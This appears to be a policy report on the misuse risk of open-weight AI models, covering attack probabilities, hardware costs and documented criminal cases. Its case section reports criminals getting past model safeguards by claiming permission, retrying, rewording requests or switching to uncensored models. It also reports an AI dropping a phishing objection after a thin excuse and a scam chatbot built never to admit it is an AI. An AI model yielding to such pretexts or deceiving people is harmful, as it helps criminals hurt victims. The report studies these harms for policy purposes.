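The table mostly shows how much depends on p, which combines the chances that a group wants to attack, tries to and succeeds. Nobody has a good estimate of p. All the values in the table are guesses, and they range from near certainty to a risk that most governments would treat as a low priority. The total also includes attacks that would have happened without the model, so judging a release requires knowing how much it increases p or N.

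The value of p also varies widely between groups. Most people who download a model will never hurt anyone, so an average p describes almost nobody. This variation has little effect on the total risk. If 100 of the 100,000 groups account for all the danger and each has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is still about 63%. But it matters a great deal for prevention, because police can watch 100 groups more easily than 100,000, provided they can find them.

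The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Groups read the same manuals, use the same models and copy one another, and a single technical obstacle may stop all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is useless for the attack, so that p is zero for every group, and a 50% chance that it works, so that p is 2 in 100,000. The average is still 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of attacks among 100,000 groups is still one a year. But the chance of at least one attack falls from 63% to 43%, while the chance of two or more rises from 26% to 30%. Shared causes make both quiet years and years with several attacks more likely, and a run of quiet years is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the groups were independent.

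The formula is therefore no use as a forecast, but it does show why "almost nobody would do that" is an incomplete answer. Even if nearly every group would refrain, the chance of an attack can still be substantial if enough groups have the means.

### The growing power of individuals

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that as people understand the world better, they build more powerful technology, which lets ordinary individuals and small groups do more good and also more damage. He notes that Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people, which was horrific but did not threaten humanity, and asks how many people someone with the same intentions could kill using later technology. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to get weapons that would kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop now.

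Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. On the graph, such recipes lie at the height where the curve of damage would reach catastrophe. We know of none today. He expects that people will eventually discover some, and that AI with far more than human ability would make this happen sooner, which he draws as a kink in the curve.

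The curves have no units, so we can't use them to judge how close we are. Nielsen also leaves open whether today's language models are anywhere near the kind of AI he has in mind. His argument applies to open-weight models only so far as they speed up discovery or make existing knowledge easier to use. He takes seriously the objection that science needs slow observation of the world as well as intelligence, though he expects advanced AI to remove many of the bottlenecks. Whether a recipe works also depends on its surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune.

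Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers the extreme case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He argues that many cities would not have survived, and that secrecy would only have delayed the outcome because other scientists would have made the same discovery.

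Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, we will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from secretly preparing terrible acts, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

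A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still threaten serious harm. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If they can instead produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because only one such team has to succeed. In both cases, a model that supplies missing skill would increase the number of teams capable of building the weapon.

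Bostrom also doubts that reducing the number of would-be destroyers would help much. Halving it would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because we don't know whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands. If our uncertainty is spread evenly over four powers of ten, halving the number shifts it by only 0.3 of a power, or about 7.5% of the range. Halving can help more with less extreme harms. In the earlier example, halving 100,000 independent groups lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 63% to 39%.

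Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The warning deserves some weight, because Bostrom's general remedy for easy mass destruction is surveillance close enough to catch anyone preparing it. In one version, everybody wears a camera and microphone around their neck. The hypothesis also includes no date, so someone could accept it completely and still think that this year's open-weight models are harmless. Even a reader who rejects it could worry about an attack that kills a few thousand people.

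### Can better defenders cancel out weaker attackers?

Defenders have better models and usually more computing power. Pilz and colleagues argue that large developers could use this lead to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They also argue that even when everyone's models are about equally good, the richer side can run many more copies. If this works, it removes most of the danger from trailing models wherever the outcome depends on attackers competing with defenders.

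*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides some experimental support. It describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems against live opponents. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service available, there was no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' rate of getting in. Defending agents often found and blocked a weakness quickly, while attacks with several stages did not reliably finish in the 15 minutes allowed. The time limit probably favoured the defence, since a gang can usually take longer. Every system also had an AI agent defending it, which most small companies lack.

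*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on the "trailing-edge" organisations that this arrangement leaves out. Research on the balance of attack and defence often asks what happens as both sides invest more. This is of little use to a company that invests nothing, because any attacker who invests at all then has the advantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly notes that many organisations struggle with even basic security practices and may not adopt better tools soon enough.

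*Cybersecurity AI* cites evidence that hospitals are slow to install security updates, and they have good reason to be careful, since a change might switch off equipment patients depend on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, which makes them hard to adopt where reliability is essential. Attackers don't face these constraints. Small firms may have no dedicated security staff, and poor states presumably lack money and specialists across whole ministries.

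The risk to these organisations depends on how the attacker's model compares with their own defences, not on how far it trails the frontier. A gang's model may be four months behind, while a clinic's defences are a year behind. On the assumptions used earlier, the gang's model would have a horizon of 12.5 hours, and a defensive tool built on a year-old frontier model would have one of 2.7 hours. Attack and defence are different tasks, so the ratio itself means little, but the gang's second-rate model is the better of the two.

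Late adopters don't have to do everything themselves. A software maker can use the best model to repair its product and send the update to every customer, including the clinic. This is probably the strongest part of the case for defence, though it works best for widely used software that updates itself and badly for old equipment whose maker has stopped supporting it. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, as in Epoch AI's Firefox tests with GLM-5.3, so it can increase the danger for those who haven't installed it yet.

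The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in hacking, and says the outcome depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and standards. It finds that AI has so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger.

In biology, a better model may not be enough to protect the defender. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The designer needs one agent that works, while the defender has to identify it, find a treatment, and make and distribute enough of that treatment in time. If a weaker model can help a group produce a working agent, a stronger model will help the defender mainly by speeding up analysis, and much of the response depends on laboratories, factories and hospitals.

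## What does a small group need besides the model file?

A small group needs a computer that can run the model, or access to someone else's. It also needs money, some technical skill, data and tools for the particular crime, secrecy, and people willing to go through with it. The computer is an obstacle for the largest models, because one that can run them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But anyone who owns or rents such a computer can sell access to the model over the internet, so a model's size protects the public less than it seems to.

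### How much memory a model takes up

The size of a model is the number of weights in it, which engineers also call parameters. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all of them in fast memory. Large models usually run on accelerators, specialised chips with fast memory of their own, and a gaming graphics card is a cheap accelerator. The weights take up

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

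Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which is called quantisation. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size but reduces the model's quality somewhat.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's launch announcement. Moonshot stored most of them at 4 bits and some at 16, which makes the file about 1.56 terabytes, according to a post on Hugging Face. Many data-centre accelerators have 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group would need at least 20 of them to hold the weights alone. Zhang puts the price of one 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 at roughly $40,000, so 20 would cost about $800,000 before servers, networking and electricity.

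Newer accelerators have more memory, so a group needs fewer of them. AMD describes running Kimi K3 on eight of its chips, each with 288 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). The weights take up 191 gibibytes on each chip, and a text of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) takes up another 14. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) puts the minimum cost of running the model at 2 million yuan, a little under $300,000. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to Northflank, a hosting company, but that is for commercial services with many simultaneous users. A gang with two or three users could manage with far fewer.

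A 30-billion-parameter model needs only about 15 gigabytes for its weights, which fits on one good graphics card. The card also has to hold a cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, and some overhead. Epoch AI gives typical values for each, which for a 30-billion-parameter model and about 8,000 tokens of text come to

15.1 (weights) + 6.6 (cache) + 2 (overhead) = 23.7 gibibytes

That is slightly too much for a 24-gigabyte card, but it fits on Nvidia's 32-gigabyte RTX 5090, which Epoch priced at under $2,500. Longer chains of reasoning need more memory. At 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 15 gibibytes and the total reaches 32 gibibytes, too much for the RTX 5090 without further compression.

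### What the small model gives up

Kimi K3 has about 93 times as many parameters as a 30-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't need 93 times as much computation for each token. It is a "mixture of experts", divided into 896 parts called experts, and it uses 16 of them at a time. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that 104 billion parameters are active for each token. The rest still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. This design lets a model hold far more knowledge without becoming much slower.

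A group that settles for the small model therefore loses breadth of knowledge and probably some reliability on long jobs. Small models can still do demanding work. Raschka, in *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, found that 30-billion-parameter models on a Mac or a small desktop machine could solve challenging programming problems at about 40 tokens a second, but a much smaller model could not. The programmer Willison (2026) got a 27-billion-parameter model on his laptop to interpret the raw weights of another model, a day after a paper had shown frontier models doing it. That was a single example, and a small model that can do one impressive task may still fail at others.

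A group could also run a large model slowly by keeping most of it on a disk and reading in parts as needed. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's active parameters come to 52 gigabytes per token. A disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second would take over 7 seconds to supply them, so a 1,000-token answer could take about two hours. Someone with a handful of questions might accept that wait, but it rules out an automated attack that works through millions of tokens.

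### How soon frontier ability reaches a home computer

Epoch compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025. The average lag depended on the measure:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
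| LM Arena (people's preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

The longest lag came from the only measure based on users' own questions. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in practice may be somewhat longer than most of these figures.

A more recent estimate, Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, found that the score of the best model a laptop could run had doubled every 10.7 months, reaching 47 in May 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Laptops had barely improved, so nearly all the gain came from better models and heavier compression. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, which would need 142 gigabytes at 4 bits, so running it takes an expensive laptop with a lot of memory. 吕 reports that Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index in July. If the two scores come from comparable versions of that index,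 the best laptop model was closer to the largest open model than the difference in hardware would suggest.

### What a run costs

AISI's hacking tests give the clearest public prices. A full-length run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

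These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed. They are also costs per run, whether or not the attack succeeded. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through, so $46 bought only part of a break-in. The figures exclude the wages of the people who built the test set-up. They also exclude what a gang would have to spend on getting into the network, by stealing or buying a password, and on using the stolen data afterwards.

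The cost of computing will rarely stop a hacking gang, and it is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a run that costs $85 today will cost between $8.50 and $17 in a year. Zhang cites AISI research in which larger token budgets were associated with higher success rates, so falling prices also let a poor group afford more tokens and a somewhat better chance of success.

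### Crimes that fit on a laptop

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that rules aimed at large models and powerful chips miss a class of harm. He took scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that beat a given average and recorded their 25th-percentile size, meaning that a quarter of them were smaller. By this measure, the size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That year was probably 2024 to 2025, since the leaderboard closed in February 2025. No model on it scored above 52%, so the trend describes fairly weak models by today's standards.

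He then estimated the computing needed for four campaigns modelled on real cases:

- Fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees, ten each over two weeks, as in a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million.
- About 65,000 political posts in two weeks, the output of a network of fake accounts around the Brexit referendum.
- About 100,000 fake nude images, for sexual extortion.
- A phone call in a cloned voice, with the model listening and replying within seconds.

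Puri ran small text, image and speech models on an older Nvidia chip, the V100, measured the computing load of each step and scaled it up to the size of the campaign. He varied the assumptions many times, then widened the ranges tenfold in each direction. Most of each range fell within what a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip can do. Ten V100s, which he says cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates. Raschka's figures also suggest that a home computer could handle the emails. At 40 tokens a second, it would write all 10,000 in about 21 hours if each were 300 tokens long.

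The simulation measures computing load, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns. In the email case, he assumes that the criminals already control company accounts, though getting that control may be the hardest part of the fraud. He cites experiments in which people recognised faked faces and voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so a small model is probably good enough for persuasion and impersonation. The results don't cover harms that need many correct steps in a row, such as breaking into a defended network.

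Restricting hardware would probably be a poor way to prevent this kind of crime. Puri estimates that the computing used for a single academic experiment on protein structures could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

### Borrowing someone else's computer

A group that wants the large model can rent the machines instead of buying them. If an 80-gigabyte accelerator rents for $3 an hour, 20 of them cost about $20,000 for two weeks. The group still needs someone who can install the model and keep it running across several machines.

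Hosted access removes that need too. An inference provider runs the model and charges by the token, so the customer needs only an account and a way to pay. Fireworks, Together AI and several other platforms supported Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, according to 张. For the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, Willison gives Moonshot's own prices as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A 100-million-token job would cost between $200 and $1,000 before any discounts, depending on the mix of tokens read and written. For the $800,000 that 20 H100s would cost, a group could run at least 800 such jobs.

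A legitimate provider can watch for abuse and close accounts, and governments could require it to do so. The model's own refusals may not add much protection beyond that. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

A criminal operator could go further and host a stripped model with no monitoring. One competent person could download the altered weights, rent or buy the machines, and sell access through an ordinary chat page. Customers would only need to know how to use a chatbot. If the operator spent $2.56 million on 64 accelerators at H100 prices, the hardware would cost about $53 a month for each of 2,000 customers over two years, before electricity, staff and profit. The operator would more likely start with a few rented machines and add more as customers arrived.

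Such a service has weaknesses that a downloaded file doesn't. Police can seize its servers, trace its payments or pose as customers, and its users have to trust a criminal with a record of everything they ask. A fraudster may accept that risk, but someone planning a massacre has more to fear, because the operator might refuse to help or inform on them, if only to avoid the attention of counter-terrorism police. Hosted stripped models therefore seem more likely to spread ordinary crime than to help the most violent groups.

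### A novice, a gang and a well-funded organisation

Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels. In the table below, the gang is Zhang's example, and the other two columns illustrate how the levels would apply to a beginner and a rich organisation.

| Attribute | Lone novice | Five-person gang | Well-funded organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types requests into existing apps | Builds automated workflows around a model | Retrains or alters the weights |
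| Knowledge of the subject | None to speak of | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions | Can carry out the work and fix problems alone |
| Organisation | One person | Informal leader, no fixed roles | 30 or more people under central command |
| Equipment | Whatever the public can buy | Rented servers and commercial hacking tools | Its own laboratories or computing centre |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
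| Time | Days or weeks | One day to a week | Six months or more |

With less than $1,000, the novice can't afford the RTX 5090 and will use a hosted service or a smaller model. Buying machines to run Kimi K3 would take most of the gang's money, so it would do better to rent. The well-funded organisation can buy the machines and run them privately.

Few violent groups belong in the last column. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, not much more than the price of 20 H100s. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, at roughly $69 million, is a rare exception. A typical cell could afford a gaming computer or a few weeks of rented machines, but not the hardware to run the largest models itself. Time can also be short. In a study of American terrorism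 cases that Zhang uses, about one in five of those with usable dates took no more than ten days to plan. That leaves little time to learn to run a large model, though plenty to open an account.

A lone attacker may have relevant training. Zhang's other example is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology with under $1,000, several months and access to a university laboratory. This person already has much of the knowledge a model could supply, and would gain more from help with planning. The gang needs information more than help with planning, and would use the model mainly to learn about its targets.

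In both examples, Zhang's codes rate skill with AI one level higher than his descriptions do. The student's code is for someone who can run their own models, but Zhang describes the student as having little experience beyond consumer apps. Only a student who can run models could use a stripped model in private instead of asking a company's chatbot, so a developer would have to settle which skill level applies before testing a model against this profile.

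### Tools, secrecy and willing people

A model that can only write text needs a program called a harness to run commands, open files and try again when something fails. Good harnesses are free to download, so needing one holds back few groups. Raschka found that one popular harness seemed to use twice as many tokens as another, so the choice of harness can double the bill.

Data and materials are harder to get. A voice-cloning fraudster needs recordings of a voice and the phone numbers of people who would recognise it. An extortion gang needs a way into a network worth attacking, and someone who wants to make a weapon needs ingredients and a place to work. A model can suggest where to look for some of these, but it can't supply them, and the group risks getting caught while looking for them.

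Zhang's six attributes don't include secrecy, which limits a group's choice of model. A small model on a home computer is the most private option and the least capable. A large hosted model is far more capable, but the host may keep records of every request. Running a large model on the group's own machines gives both privacy and capability, but few groups can afford the machines, and sellers may notice the purchases.

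The size of the group matters too. If each member has an independent 2% chance per year of talking, getting arrested or changing sides, the chance that the group keeps its secret for a year is 0.98 raised to the number of members, or about 90% for five people and 36% for fifty. Larger groups can divide up the work and survive setbacks, which is why Zhang treats size as a strength, but they also have more people who might give them away. A model that can do the work of a programmer, translator or researcher lets a group stay small, which may help a secretive cell more than saving money on wages.

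The model can't supply the wish to do harm, which Zhang's taxonomy also leaves out. A gang can pay people to commit fraud. But a group that wants to kill strangers has far fewer people to choose from, and some of its recruits will back out. If a model reduces the number of accomplices an attack needs from ten to two, the organiser needs only two people willing to go through with it. Their work would be largely physical, such as collecting money, handling materials or carrying a weapon to its target.

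## What have criminals already done with AI models?

Criminals have used AI models to break into companies, extort money, run scams and make fake sexual images. Individuals or small groups carried out some of the hacking campaigns with far less skill than such work used to require. Most of the documented hacking cases involved closed models or commercial services. Investigators have also confirmed attacks with open-weight models, but the best documented of these didn't depend on anyone publishing the weights.

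Criminals other than specialist hackers also use AI. Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism*, a June 2026 report on the EU's most threatening criminal networks, lists AI among the tools these networks use to expand their operations while keeping their risks low.

### Hacking and extortion with closed models

In June 2026, the research group OALABS published an analysis of logs from an unskilled hacker who had breached at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes him as a young man, probably in Addis Ababa, who worked mainly through Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets Claude run commands on a computer. He often gave only a vague instruction to look at a target, and Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. He also carelessly asked Claude to edit his CV,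 which contained his full name and education.

The safeguards hardly slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine violations of its rules and OpenAI's Codex flagged one, and he usually got past these objections by claiming he had permission. Most came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He eventually got a list of suggestions, but he still needed a buyer or a victim who would pay, which the model couldn't supply. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

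Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a much broader campaign. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or very small group got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic in and out of a network) in over 55 countries. The attackers had low to medium technical skill and used at least two commercial AI services to plan their work and write their tools. They relied on weak passwords and exploited no flaws in the firewalls. In several organisations they also copied every account's login details and targeted the backups, which attackers often do before using ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

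Amazon thinks a campaign of this size would once have taken a larger and more skilled team. But the attackers mostly failed at anything beyond the easiest attacks. They couldn't fix attack code that didn't work, or improvise when the AI's plan didn't fit the network they were attacking, so they moved on to easier targets.

More skilled criminals seem to gain more from AI models. Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied records of criminals' conversations with the models and concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can do with one. Beginners produced working tools that they couldn't improve, while experts built sophisticated systems for breaking into networks.

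Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what experienced criminals did with Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They posted it on a public website to press the company into paying. Another affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one attack, the criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

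Some attackers have motives other than money. Anthropic also found a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

The models' contribution is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the crimes without them. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so Claude probably helped each of its affiliates work faster and handle more victims. The man in Addis Ababa might not have breached a single company without AI, so it probably increased his abilities more than the affiliates', even though they did far more damage.

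### Ransomware gangs

Many ransomware gangs lend their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) covers affiliates of two gangs, INC and The Gentlemen, who targeted an estimated 62 organisations. AI agents carried out the break-ins, while a human chose the victims and approved each step. Much of the damage still resulted from reused passwords. In one case, one password gave access to the victim's servers, backups and security systems.

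An affiliate of a third gang, Rhysida, had less success. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) reports that most of the affiliate's attempts failed, including a scan of hundreds of thousands of British web addresses that produced no confirmed break-in. The attempts that worked used leaked passwords and one flaw that the victims hadn't fixed.

In a case known as JadePuffer, a single hacker used AI agents for most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation with the victim. One agent rewrote its own failed attack code in 31 seconds. But an analyst quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said that the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack didn't lock the data in a way that allowed recovery. A victim who paid might not have recovered the data, and the hacker might not have received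 the money.

Most of these attacks didn't need the best model. They succeeded by exploiting weak passwords, leaked logins and old flaws, which are common in the poorly defended organisations that a second-rate model threatens most. The Addis Ababa hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. But Anthropic puts stricter safeguards on those, so criminals may have had to use weaker ones.

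In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren argues that the Addis Ababa hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine. This is Uren's judgement, not a test result. AISI's tests make the claim plausible for a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5 on a simulated network.

### Attacks with open-weight models

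In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the clearest case so far. A Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai connected DeepSeek to software that let it search for targets, choose which flaws to try and launch attacks. The hacker sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram.

In a session on May 7, the agent tried to attack one product, failed, judged it not worth more effort and looked for a better target. It chose a popular program with 25,209 installations in China, sampled about 100 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but their settings blocked the attack. Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours' worth of manual target analysis in minutes, but every attack it ran by itself failed. The hacker carried out all the confirmed successful attacks by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running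 commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 considers the failures narrow because targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. That is fair, but attackers routinely face such obstacles, and a capable human would have found a way around some of them or picked different targets. The manual attacks in the same campaign succeeded.

The hacker also used DeepSeek through the company's online service, so he or she didn't need to download the weights. DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the account, as OpenAI did with an account it believes was linked to the campaign. The campaign could have gone ahead unchanged if DeepSeek had kept its weights private and offered the same service with the same light safeguards, so although the criminal found an open-weight model useful, the case doesn't show that publishing the weights made the difference.

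The security company CrowdStrike found four more groups that used DeepSeek's open-weight models between May and August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* report, one group compromised at least 15 organisations in an attack on Argentine health care. Two of the groups had less technical skill but still got into several targets. The groups relied mostly on Claude, so the open models can explain only part of what they achieved.

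In a case from Talos, a model's refusal got in a hacker's way, and switching to a model without refusals removed the obstacle. The Spanish-speaking hacker was trying to break into small apps that run inside Telegram when the first model refused. The hacker switched to an "uncensored" model, which continued the attack. In at least one app, the agent took a database with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. The uncensored model could have been an open-weight model with its refusals removed or a hosted service that never refuses, so the case is consistent with the concern about published weights but doesn't confirm it.

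Criminals have had good reasons to stay with closed models. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take a lot of expertise and computing power to run. Inference providers already remove much of that difficulty. The safeguards on closed models also haven't been strict enough to drive many people away. When a model refused a request from the INC and Gentlemen affiliates, they reworded it instead of switching to another model.

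Unit 42 thinks the hacker it described chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. If developers of closed models tighten their safeguards, more criminals will probably make the same choice, and the share of attacks that use open models could rise even if those models don't improve.

### What the underground market sells

Criminals who don't want to run a model can buy access from other criminals. Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon told Axios that underground markets sell closed models with their safeguards bypassed, custom-made models and AI hacking tools. Anthropic describes a related trade in stolen keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service. The key's owner is billed for the buyer's use, and any crimes appear to come from the owner's account. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

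Sellers also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent the requests to a different model and stole the customers' logins. A seller who advertises their own unrestricted model could be running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, or forwarding customers' requests to a closed model. Counting these services therefore doesn't show how many use open-weight models.

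Some criminals want better models than they can download. A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but every attempt failed.

Models stripped of their safeguards cost nothing to download. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers label them as having no safeguards. Users downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The number of new ones each month rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026. These figures show that such models are popular and easy to get, but they are weak evidence of criminal use. One person or automated system can download the same file many times, and many people want an uncensored model for fiction, research or private conversation.

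SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* reports that criminals are increasingly interested in open models fine-tuned for crime and run on their own computers, where no provider can see the requests. The company calls early examples of AI-driven ransomware clumsy and has seen no fundamentally new kind of attack.

### Fraud and impersonation

A fraudster can use a model to write convincing messages, hold conversations with many victims at once, or build the websites and apps for a scam. Talos found a Russian-speaking fraudster building a chatbot to persuade people to hand over money, mainly cryptocurrency, with instructions never to admit that it was an AI. Anthropic found that the operators of a network of fake dating apps were using Claude. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also used Claude to work on an online shop for stolen payment cards, which came with the cardholders' personal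 details and a map of their addresses.

Axios reports that the software company Elastic uncovered a bank fraud scheme that targeted financial organisations in Mexico and relied partly on AI-written malware.

Another case from Talos shows that a model can take over much of the work and do it badly. An experienced bulk emailer with tens of millions of addresses wanted to send people notices about their "accounts" on a website that many of them had probably never joined. The AI first described this as close to phishing. It dropped this objection when the man said the addresses belonged to former users, and then built and ran most of the system. The emails failed a basic check of their origin throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit them. The man knew email well but not programming, and the AI's later work was largely fixing its own mistakes.

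If Puri's estimates are right, a gang could run many of its scams at home with a small open-weight model. It is much harder to find out whether many gangs do. Victims of romance scams can tell the police how much they lost, but usually not whether a person or a model wrote the messages, let alone which model.

Totals of money lost could also miss AI's first effects on scams. Organised scam operations employed people to write to victims before chatbots were good enough to do it. If an operation replaces half its staff with a model, its costs fall and its profits rise, even if it steals the same amount. Losses would rise only later, if cheaper scams let the operation reach more victims or drew in new gangs.

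### Sexual images

An offender who wants a fake nude, or a sexual image of a child, needs only an image model, a computer that can run it and, often, a photograph. The picture itself causes the harm, or the offender threatens to use it in an extortion attempt. One person with almost no technical skill can make such an image once somebody else has adapted a model and shared it.

Open weights matter more directly here than in the known hacking cases described above, where the hackers mostly got what they wanted from services whose operators could monitor them. A company that runs a closed image service can refuse the request, keep a record and report the user to the police. It will miss some cases, but an offender who asks still risks being caught. Nobody monitors a model running on a home computer, and its user can leave out the safety filter.

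Fake sexual imagery is probably the clearest existing case of harm from published weights, though that judgment rests more on how the abuse works than on good statistics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-made scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images as well documented, but says that systematic data on their prevalence and severity is limited. Even a complete count of AI-made abuse images wouldn't show how many came from open-weight models, because people often can't tell from an image which model made it. Some of the images come from commercial services with weak safeguards and would exist even if every developer kept its weights private.

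The models needed for this abuse are already public. Withholding a new image model might stop offenders from making more realistic pictures or videos, but they would still have the current models.

### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Investigators can report only the cases they discover, and they often discover them through a company's monitoring or a criminal's mistake.

| Source | Attackers | Model | How the case came to light |
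|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | One man with little skill | Claude, some Codex | The owner of a hacked server copied his files |
| AWS | One person or a very small group | At least two commercial services | They left their files on a public server |
| Anthropic | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | Anthropic detected the misuse |
| The Hacker News | Ransomware affiliates | Commercial models | They left a directory open to the internet |
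| Unit 42 | One hacker | Mainly DeepSeek's online service | The AI agent exposed the hacker's files by accident |
| Bot Mutiny | Four groups | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | They left their servers open to the internet |

Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so its reports will never reveal an attack carried out entirely with a downloaded model. As developers of closed models publish more about misuse, their own models account for a larger share of the public record.

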